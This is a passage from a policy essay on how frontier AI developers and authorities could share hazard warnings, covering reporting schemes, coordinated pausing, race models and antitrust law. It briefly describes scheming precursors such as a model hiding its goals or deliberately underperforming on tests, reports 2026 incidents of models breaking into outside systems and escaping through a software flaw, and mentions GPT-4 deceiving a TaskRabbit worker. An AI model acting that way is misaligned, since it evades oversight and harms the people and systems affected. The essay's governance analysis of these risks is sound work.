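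Under some framework clauses, a notice that a competitor had passed a threshold could even give a developer a reason to be less cautious. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. In its framework, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had built a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards.

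Independent evaluators see several companies' models, so they might be well placed to pass on warnings. But all twelve frameworks scored zero for commitments to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### Sending warnings through an authority

An authority can reach companies that don't belong to an industry body, and the law can require developers to report to it. The authority then has to decide what to pass on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes making that decision by dividing the information into three groups.

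Only governments would receive details of how a developer builds and plans to use its models, including training data and methods. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks, such as test results, accidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities, and about the precautions the developer had taken. The two kinds of information overlap in practice, because a technique for making a model safer can also make it more useful.

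Kolt and colleagues add a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. This discourages companies from taking their rivals' findings without sharing their own. However, it also withholds information from a secretive company whose mistakes could harm everyone. An exception for urgent hazards would fix this and largely preserve the incentive to contribute, since companies would still have to share information to receive routine test results.

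Developers would get some reports without the sender's name, while officials would know who sent them. But there are so few frontier companies that a rival may recognise the sender from the tests described.

The scheme could be voluntary or mandatory. In the voluntary version, companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In the mandatory version, the law would protect companies from liability arising from their reports and punish false reporting. Kolt and colleagues leave the deadlines open. They also acknowledge that requiring developers to disclose test results may lead some to test less rigorously, so developers would also need to be required to test.

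O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and designed a system for getting warnings to whoever can reduce the danger. A *finder*, such as a developer or an outside researcher, reports a dangerous capability to a *coordinator*, preferably an office in the American government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to *defenders*, who include government agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order.

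They want Congress to require developers of the most capable models to report, and to let everyone else report voluntarily. They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They do not choose a deadline, but cite existing cyber rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour.

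In one invented scenario, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. The company and several agencies then use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. A year later, a hostile country builds an equally capable model, but its attacks achieve little.

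Nobody in this scenario warns the later developer. The plan works because society is ready by the time that developer's model arrives. Project Glasswing takes much the same approach. But the scenario allows a year for repairs, longer than open-weight developers have recently taken to catch up.

The other scenario concerns a biological hazard that cannot be fixed quickly. Outside researchers find that a design tool can propose viruses that DNA manufacturers' screening would not recognise, and forecasts suggest that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Officials confirm the finding in a laboratory, ask the developer to restrict access, and work with manufacturers to improve screening.

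Rival developers could still hear about a hazard under this system. One possible response that O'Brien and colleagues list is to order tests of other models trained on a similar scale, to find out whether the capability is more widespread. A rival that received such an order would learn what to look for without learning much about the first model. But O'Brien and colleagues also want as few people as possible to know about a capability until defenders have had time to respond. The coordinator would have to decide case by case whether to alert rivals, and a foreign developer might never hear about the hazard.

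The coordinator could also fail because it receives too many reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed a different body, an information-sharing centre that would receive documentation on a powerful model's whole development and release. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a centre dealing with every kind of AI risk would receive an enormous number of reports and be slow to notice the few that matter.

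### Warning before the capability is complete

By the time a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, competitors may be close behind. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) therefore propose sending notices about "precursory capabilities", simpler skills a model needs before it can acquire the dangerous one. They compare the model to a burglar who can't open a vault without knowing how to pick locks, or pick locks without good coordination.

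Pistillo and Stix illustrate the idea with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers do not share. The model must first be able to reason that people can affect it. Later it might work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. It can then hide its goals or deliberately do badly in tests, and finally do so under close supervision. Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

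A developer would report each precursory skill when its tests first detected it, before releasing the model. The reports would go to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies such as AISI. The institutes would keep a report more secret the closer the skill was to the red line, and would alert one another across borders if the recipient could protect the information. The arrangement would be voluntary and would carry out a 2024 commitment by leading developers to share details with trusted bodies. Most institutes cannot punish companies, which should make companies more willing to talk to them.

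The main difficulty is choosing the right skills to track. If the list is wrong, a model may reach the red line by a route that nobody was watching. Today's models can already reason about themselves, so nobody would learn anything from notices about the earliest zone. The paper's four recommendations also don't include a step in which an institute warns rival developers. An institute could do this with a method that Pistillo and Stix borrow from intelligence agencies for sharing between governments. The agencies write some secret reports with a short, detachable section that they can share more widely and that has enough detail to act on.

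### Coordinated pausing

The proposals so far say little about what a rival must do with a warning. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, has an answer in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive a notice and pause related work.
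4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement that commits them to pause under stated conditions. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any one model failed the auditor's tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

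If competitors agree to stop work when one of them reports a danger, an honest developer doesn't lose ground to them by reporting it. However, such an agreement could break competition law, which the paper treats as a serious obstacle. Companies outside the agreement could also use the time to catch up.

If one developer's warning stops every developer, a false alarm would stop them all needlessly. Suppose ten developers each run a set of tests that wrongly signals danger 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one developer gets a false alarm in any round of testing. An independent body should therefore repeat a failed test before the whole field pauses, or at least before a long pause. The rule for restarting matters just as much, because a company that is behind might want its rivals to stay paused.

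### Lessons from aviation

Aviation handles minor incidents and dangerous defects through separate systems. For minor incidents, NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system since 1976 for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report hazards to NASA, whose analysts contact them if more detail is needed and remove anything that identifies the people involved. The analysts alert the FAA or others who can correct the hazard, and add the anonymous report to a public database. In return, the FAA generally does not penalise a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

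An AI version of the American aviation reporting system could collect warnings from engineers who notice something odd in a test before their managers understand its importance, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its brief that voluntary channels work better than compulsory reports for near misses, because companies share less when sharing brings further obligations. That argument serves the interests of the Forum's members, but the aviation system is built on much the same idea. Its anonymity is harder to copy because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier laboratories.

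The FAA issues binding airworthiness directives for dangerous defects. A manufacturer that learns of certain serious failures must report them to the FAA, normally within 24 hours. The FAA then judges whether the unsafe condition is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type. If so, it issues a directive that identifies the aircraft affected, the inspection or repair they need, and the deadline. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA usually consults the public before issuing a directive, but it can act immediately in an emergency.

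Even a binding notice that reaches everyone can be inadequate. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive within ten days that changed the instructions to pilots but left the faulty flight-control software in place. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, and regulators then grounded the aircraft.

The larger problem with the comparison is that two AI companies can reach the same dangerous capability with different designs. A directive could require both to run a test, but could seldom prescribe the same repair. All aircraft of one type share a design and a maker responsible for it, and the regulator knows which part to replace and who operates the aircraft. The comparison works better for an open-weight model and its modified versions, which share an origin, though nobody keeps a register of the copies. It works best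 for shared equipment. Irregular's clients in 2026 were much like airlines with the same faulty part, and an authority could have ordered all of them to check their test connections.

### Lessons from software flaws

O'Brien and colleagues took coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the security industry's usual procedure, as their model. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. If several companies use the same code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together. Those involved then publish the flaw and the fix, ideally at the same time.

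The finder of a software flaw usually sets a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the problem. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix. O'Brien and colleagues also want to copy the American cybersecurity agency's system for sorting flaws by the response they need, which uses labels from "Track" to "Act". These labels would help a rival developer see which notices require it to stop work and which can wait.

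This procedure works well for jailbreaks, because the company wants to remove them and the same trick may work on other companies' models. It also suits the software flaws that a model discovers. It works poorly for the model's ability to find flaws in code, because customers pay for that ability. A company cannot remove it without making the product worse, and the next company's model will have it anyway. An automatic publication date also makes less sense when no repair is coming.

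### One finding, three notices

Different readers need different notices about the same discovery. Suppose a developer called Larkfield tests an unreleased model on a simulated water company. In 12 of 40 runs, the model gets from the office network to the pump controls, which Larkfield's previous model never did in 40 runs. The new model succeeds only when testers let it work for more than ten hours. Larkfield reports this to an authority, which then writes two more versions for other readers.

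| Field | For the authority | For rival developers | For the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Larkfield, with a contact on call day and night | The authority, on behalf of "a frontier developer" | The authority |
| Deadline | 24 hours after discovery | 72 hours after discovery | 30 days, or sooner if attacks begin |
| Urgency | Act | Act | Advice to water companies |
| Finding | 12 successes in 40 runs, against none for the previous model; full records | Success in about a third of runs, against none for the previous model | Some new AI models may be able to attack industrial controls |
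| Test conditions | Safeguards off; list of tools; up to 20 hours per run | Safeguards off; no success in runs under ten hours | None |
| Model | Identifier, stage of development, computing power used in training | None | None |
| Method of attack | Full description, for named officials only | None; a test is available from the authority | None |
| Precautions so far | Internal use stopped; stronger protection against theft | No unattended use until the developer has working safeguards | The developer has not released the model |
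| Confidence | One team, one simulated network | Unconfirmed; update due in seven days | Result of the authority's own repeat test |
| Response | Repeat the test; warn makers of pump controls | Run the test before wider use; reply within 14 days | Separate pump controls from office networks |

The most useful detail for a rival is the ten-hour limit. A rival that ran the same test for four hours would probably find nothing and conclude that its model was safe. The detail reveals little about how Larkfield trained its model, so Larkfield loses almost nothing by sharing it.

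Kolt and colleagues would give the authority more information than the table lists, including the model's architecture and training methods, so that officials understand the technology well enough to regulate it. O'Brien and colleagues would leave these details out because they are trade secrets that thieves might target. For a hazard notice, O'Brien and colleagues make the stronger argument, since officials can repeat Larkfield's test without knowing how the model works.

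The promised update is also important because the first notice goes out before anybody has confirmed the result, and Larkfield may be wrong about the cause, as Anthropic partly was in July 2026. If the authority finds that the simulated network had an unrealistic weakness, rivals need to hear that too, or they will take the next notice less seriously.

A developer outside the authority's reach, perhaps in another country, would see only the public notice. It would learn that the danger exists but would not learn about the ten-hour limit or the test. The authority could add both to the notice if it judged that they would help careful developers more than attackers.

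## When sharing a warning adds to the danger

Before an authority passes on a warning, it has to consider who else will learn from it. Attackers may discover that something is possible, or how to do it. Competitors may discover that they are behind and test less as they rush to catch up. Either effect could outweigh the warning's benefit to careful developers.

### What can leak from an evaluation

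Shevlane and colleagues listed four hazards of testing models for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results. The most direct is that the work spreads the capability. A published result can show a hostile government that a new kind of attack is feasible, much as knowing that an atomic bomb could work was valuable in the 1940s. Test questions can become training data for someone else's model, and elicitation methods work just as well for an attacker. A developer that deliberately trains a dangerous model to study it also creates a model that others may want to steal.

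Keeping a dangerous capability secret does less good once people know it is possible. After April 2026, anyone who followed the subject knew that a language model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Within four months, Z.ai announced a model trained for that skill, as one would expect if the publicity around Mythos Preview encouraged imitators. But customers wanted the skill for defence, so Z.ai might have built the model anyway. Publishing the first proof that a model can design a new biological weapon would be more dangerous, because few people would already know it was possible and nobody could issue a patch.

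Shevlane and colleagues also feared that a company shown a rival's results before release would rush out its own product. Another hazard they identify is superficial safety. If test questions circulate, developers may train on them, by accident or in order to pass, and passing then no longer shows that a model is safe. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some tests private, but later developers then cannot run those tests themselves.

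The remaining hazard is harm during the test itself. The 2023 example was mild. Evaluators had GPT-4 send deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The break-ins of 2026 were far worse, and a warning could lead to more of them, because an authority that asks twenty developers to check for a hacking skill is asking for twenty more rounds of testing with the filters off. Any request to run such a test should therefore come with instructions for containing it.

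### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the fear that rivals will cut corners. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.

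A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team that knows only its own capability does best with a safety level of half that capability. If team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. Capability minus safety level is then 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so A wins, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

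Now suppose both capabilities are public. A can see that B is only 0.4 behind and could overtake A by dropping its precautions. A therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 per cent. If B's capability had been only 0.4, A would have seen that B could not catch up and taken full precautions, and the risk would have fallen to zero.

Public knowledge thus makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. The formulas in the paper give the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

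| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row is the paper's best-known result, that more knowledge brings more danger. The middle row shows less hostile teams in a race where cutting corners matters more than skill. In that race, teams that know everything about one another are safer than teams that know only about themselves. With five hostile teams, most of the danger comes from the extra competitors, and what they know about each other hardly matters. Sharing warnings across a crowded field may therefore add little danger.

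In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In a race between two states, state 1 wins with probability e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, and *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A state whose *k* is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 88 per cent if m = 10.

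When *m* is very large, luck disappears and the result matches that of Armstrong and colleagues. Both papers find that enmity raises the risk and that teams knowing nothing are never more dangerous than teams knowing only their own strength. But the later paper finds public knowledge safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one simulation with strong enmity, public knowledge stopped being safer at about *m* = 6, where a team with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

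Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the country hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength and offered no proof. The Americans believed they were behind and had built 40 missiles by 1961, when they learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public knowledge might have calmed that race. These cases show how the model works but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit it.

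It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. The leading companies overtake one another within weeks and all keep their customers, which suggests that small leads matter little. But a company that expects AI to automate AI research may still believe that a short lead will become permanent, and will then behave as though *m* were large.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a version in which the loser of the race can cause disasters, because losers run dangerous tests too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version is closer to the events of 2026, when four companies' models broke into outside systems regardless of which company was ahead.

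### Knowing who is ahead and knowing what is dangerous

Both models assume that every team knows exactly how much risk its safety level carries, but real developers don't, which is the reason for warning them. A company may believe that its precautions are 90 per cent reliable when a hazard it has never heard of makes them 50 per cent reliable. The models also assume that every precaution slows a team down, whereas a warning that comes with a ready-made test reduces the delay. They therefore estimate one harm of sharing warnings and leave out the benefit.

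A developer that announces "our model can do X" warns rivals about a hazard but also shows them where it stands in the race. How far it can give the warning without revealing its progress depends on what it has found. Anthropic could describe the open connection at Irregular without revealing anything about its models' abilities. Misbehaviour is harder to describe without giving such information away. When OpenAI reported that its models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, it also told competitors how well those models could hack.

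Warnings about dangerous capabilities are the hardest case, but even these often leak little to competitors, who can test a released model for themselves. The leading American companies also match one another so quickly that each already knows roughly where it stands. The leak matters most when the model is unreleased and well ahead of the others.

For such cases, Shevlane and colleagues sketch a policy in which developers would promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment problems, but would describe the training only in outline unless the training method was the cause. They would report a dangerous capability only by stating that the model had passed a threshold, set high enough to reveal little, and would withhold the details until deployment. Waiting for deployment would have been useless in July 2026, when one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an internal prototype.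 A high threshold also delays the warning, and a close competitor may be only weeks behind.

The events after that break-in are weak evidence against the race models. OpenAI's announcement did not visibly make competitors hurry, and Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations to search its records. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that cited the accident and called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day. But such statements are easy to make, and companies went on releasing stronger models that autumn. Competitors may also respond more cautiously to news of an accident than to news of a profitable capability.

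### What competition law allows

Amodei also wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

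Sharing incident reports or testing each other's models would probably survive that weighing, according to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He thinks uncertainty deters companies all the same, because an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. The law is much harder on agreements to stop work. Felstead goes through the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed:

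- A company that pauses on its own initiative has made no agreement, so section 1 hardly applies.
- Companies that sign a contract to pause risk outright condemnation for limiting output.
- Companies that promise a shared auditor to pause when any model fails are also at risk, though objective tests would give them an argument for the rule of reason.
- Companies that pause because the law requires it commit no violation.

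A company takes far less legal risk by telling a competitor about a hazard than by agreeing with the competitor to stop. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a defence by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

American enforcers have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said as a personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He worried that incumbents would use both to keep out challengers.

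Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the government was considering updating its guidance on sharing cyber threat information to cover AI. Woodward offered to meet any frontier company with a concern, but said none had asked. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

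The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's survey of competition experts, found similar views in November. Most respondents opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent warned that industry groups have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance also has limits, because it covers only what the agencies intend to do, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, so companies have some reason to fear litigation.

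Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the most useful distinction. Incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques resemble the cyber-threat information that American agencies approved for sharing between companies in 2014. Discussions of capabilities, training investment and release dates carry more antitrust risk. The race models suggest almost the same boundary. The information that most worries competition lawyers also shows a competitor how far ahead or behind it is, so a company that leaves it out of a warning reduces both the antitrust risk and the risk from racing.

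Some legal protection already exists. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, and courts must apply the rule of reason. The act excludes agreements that restrict a product's marketing or distribution. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. Felstead supports a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would go further by exempting exchanges of information meant to prevent or reduce a "frontier model risk".

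Uncertainty about antitrust law probably discourages the deeper kinds of cooperation between AI companies, but it does not explain why a company fails to report a faulty test connection. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint safety evaluation in 2025 to publicly released models, and cites a suggestion that antitrust worries discourage work on unreleased ones. Trade secrets would explain the limit equally well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the companies shared information without waiting for an exemption when they wanted to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

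### Secrets, lawsuits and reprisals

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company therefore needs a confidentiality agreement before it describes an unreleased model to anyone, and it won't have time to negotiate one during an emergency.

A company that reports its own accident also gives evidence to victims and prosecutors. On 3 December, the Justice Department published guidance confirming it will prosecute misconduct involving AI under existing law. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department also expects companies to have controls that detect problems quickly. A company that avoids looking for accidents therefore takes a legal risk too. The liability rules in the proposed SAFE AI Act would give companies more reason to be careful, but also more to lose by reporting accidents.

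Congress could reduce that conflict by barring courts from admitting a prompt and honest hazard notice as evidence against the company that sent it. Victims could still sue using logs and testimony, but some would lose the clearest account of what happened. That loss seems acceptable if companies would otherwise not write the account at all, and less acceptable once the law requires them to report.

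Employees who share a warning also risk retaliation. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a substantial catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators or rival developers. A researcher who tells METR about a hazard may therefore have to rely on the company's own rules for protection, as the dispute involving three dismissed OpenAI researchers shows. Adding accredited evaluators to the permitted recipients would help, provided the law covered only safety information and not a company's training methods.

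### What each remedy costs

Giving recipients different levels of detail limits leaks, but the protection weakens quickly as more recipients get the same document. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 6 per cent with three recipients and 33 per cent with twenty. A 33 per cent chance is too high for a document describing a method of attack, but a leaked notice that only lists what to test would do little harm.

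Limiting a warning to a small group can also create competition problems. ProMarket objects that Project Glasswing lets its members secure their products before competitors can, and argues that such a closed group may attract antitrust scrutiny.

Companies can hide how far ahead they are by reporting which thresholds a model has passed instead of its scores, but the report is useful only if the recipients know what the thresholds mean. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including Chinese researchers, says competitors could share carefully defined risk thresholds in their own interest. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on safety standards while competing for sales. Companies can publish the definition of a threshold without revealing whose model has passed it.

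A neutral intermediary can remove names and scores before sharing a warning. Firms could also use it to collude, so American Action Forum proposes requiring a minimum number of contributing firms, or capping any one firm's share of the data, before an intermediary releases the combined results. Such rules suit industries with dozens of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a minimum of five contributors might block most warnings. Urgent warnings would need an exception.

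Delaying a warning gives defenders time and protects a product launch, but another developer may run into the same hazard in the meantime. A delay makes sense when somebody is using it to repair a flaw, but much less sense when the warning is about a testing accident that any developer could repeat the next day.

A leader could also offer its rivals something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model of technology races, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. For AI, the leader might offer safeguards or computing time for safety tests. It would need to ensure that this help did not also make the rival's model more capable.

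### What to share, and with whom

The case against sharing is strong for some kinds of information and weak for others.

| Information | Main danger in sharing it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of a testing accident | Lawsuits against the sender | All developers and testers, immediately |
| Safeguards and containment methods | Attackers study them for weaknesses | All developers; the public in outline |
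| Threshold definitions and general test conditions | Developers train to pass | Everyone, while evaluators keep some tests private |
| News that an unreleased model has passed a threshold | Competitors hurry | An authority immediately; developers near that level soon afterwards, without name or score |
| Exact scores, training plans and release dates | Competitors hurry, and may collude | An authority, if it needs them |
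| Test questions and detailed elicitation methods | Others acquire the capability | An authority and vetted testers |
| Working methods of attack | Attackers use them | An authority and those who can repair the weakness |

An authority can share how long to run a test and what kinds of tools to use, while withholding the prompts and training data that took experts months to produce. Test conditions and elicitation methods overlap, and Shevlane and colleagues, read strictly, would keep both secret. But the ten-hour limit in Larkfield's imaginary warning would help an attacker very little.

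The hardest case is an unreleased model that has passed a threshold, particularly in biology. A developer close behind might race to match it if warned, but might also already have the same capability without knowing. An authority should usually share the warning, because a close competitor can guess at the leader's progress from many sources but may have no other way to learn what to test for. If the competitor is a year behind, the authority can wait while it confirms the result and prepares a test.

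## What a later developer should have to do

A developer can receive a hazard notice and do nothing about it. Neither California nor New York expressly requires a company to act on what other developers have found. Europe's Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closer. It asks signatories to take account of serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", which can include other companies' models. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident. If either kind of event suggests that a signatory's own risks are unacceptable, the signatory has to reassess its safety framework and update its report on the model.

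However, the signatory decides whether the other model is similar and whether the event is relevant, and it only has to update the report within a "reasonable" time. After the Hugging Face break-in, a signatory could have decided that its own test environment was different and that it didn't need to change anything. More specific duties would reduce this discretion.

### Four possible duties

A regulator could require four things of later developers, separately or together.

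| Duty | What triggers it | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for known hazards | A plan to train a large model, and later a plan to release it | A few tests, and staff time to follow the list | The list omits a hazard or describes it too vaguely |
| Presume a shared danger | A score close to that of a model with a confirmed hazard | Weeks of testing for models that prove harmless | Overall scores predict a particular skill poorly |
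| Run common tests | Any release above a low size limit | Building the tests and renewing them | Every developer has the same blind spot |
| Match earlier safeguards or justify a difference | A confirmed hazard in the developer's own model | Monitoring, refused requests and lost customers | Each developer points to a laxer one |

Developers should check for known hazards before training as well as before release, because some precautions have to start early. Moonshot, for example, could leave cyber-related data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only if it decided to beforehand. European law already provides a convenient time for the check. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, the level at which the AI Act's strictest duties normally begin. Companies plan large training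 runs in advance, so many will know this before training ends. The Commission could reply with a current list of known hazards and a test for each. It isn't obliged to, but signatories would have to take the list into account because the Code requires them to consider relevant information from the AI Office.

Such tests would cost little compared with training a frontier model and would be most useful to companies with few safety staff. But a list covers only hazards that somebody has found and reported. The ten-hour limit in Larkfield's imaginary notice would help a developer choose a test, but a vague entry such as "advanced hacking" would not.

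A presumption of shared danger would put the burden of proof on the later developer. Once testers had confirmed a hazard in one model, any developer with a model about as capable would have to treat their own as dangerous until tests showed otherwise. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is already presumed to match the most advanced ones, though its developer can argue otherwise. Applying the same approach to a particular hazard would go further than the Act or the Code.

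The burden of proof matters because tests can miss dangerous skills. Suppose eight in ten models at a certain capability level have a dangerous skill, and a test detects it in 70 per cent of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. A model that passes still has about a 55 per cent chance of having the skill. If it passes a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance is still 26 per cent. If only one in ten such models had the skill, a single pass would lower the chance to 3 per cent. A clean result should therefore reassure a regulator much less when other models at the same capability level have already shown the skill.

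Most of the burden would fall on developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so clearing a model could take a month. The presumption would also be wrong quite often, because a model can be strong at one task and weak at another. Kimi K3 completed one of AISI's simulated attacks but did far worse than the best closed models at writing exploits. A specialised biology model could be dangerous in its own field despite a low overall score. Regulators should compare models on the relevant skill wherever a good test of it exists.

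Common tests would make such comparisons easier. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that regulators struggle to compare developers' biological evaluations because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Shared tests would also save money. If a good test costs $500,000 to build and $5,000 to run, twenty developers would spend $10.1 million building and running their own, but $600,000 if they shared one. All twenty would also miss whatever the shared test misses, so a regulator should treat it as a minimum and require developers to look further. The Code already calls for signatories to do "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviour.

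A later developer should have to match the protection that the first developer's safeguards give, but by any method that works. A company that releases open weights cannot monitor users, so it would have to justify its release another way, such as by showing that it had kept the dangerous skill out of the model. Requiring exact copies of the first developer's safeguards could also preserve excessive caution, since Anthropic later removed most of Fable 5's blocks on biology requests.

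A later developer's most likely excuse for weaker safeguards is that a similar model is already available without safeguards. Some companies' safety frameworks allow for this argument in marginal-risk clauses. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the EU's AI Office, after a meeting with signatories in July 2026, limited these clauses to exceptional circumstances and set strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

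The Code applies a similar argument to theft. A signatory need not protect a model's weights if anybody can download a more capable model. That is reasonable when a thief would gain nothing, but the comparison should cover the dangerous skill as well as general ability.

### When a developer can rely on earlier work

A later developer shouldn't have to repeat work that doesn't depend on whose model is being tested. It can reuse another company's account of how an attack might happen, its test designs and its containment methods. Reusing test results is riskier, but the Code allows it through a provision on "similarly safe or safer models", which lets a developer compare a new model with an earlier "safe reference model" for each risk.

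The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- it came out before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has the report;
- the developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, both for general ability and for the risk in question, though the developer can ignore small increases that don't materially add to the risk. There must also be no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The developer has to leave a margin for errors and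 missing information.

A developer that meets these conditions still has to identify the new model's risks and run the benchmarks. But it can skip independent outside evaluation for the risk concerned, and it doesn't have to give outside researchers free access after release. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's models as an example. If a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can do much less for Sonnet and Haiku.

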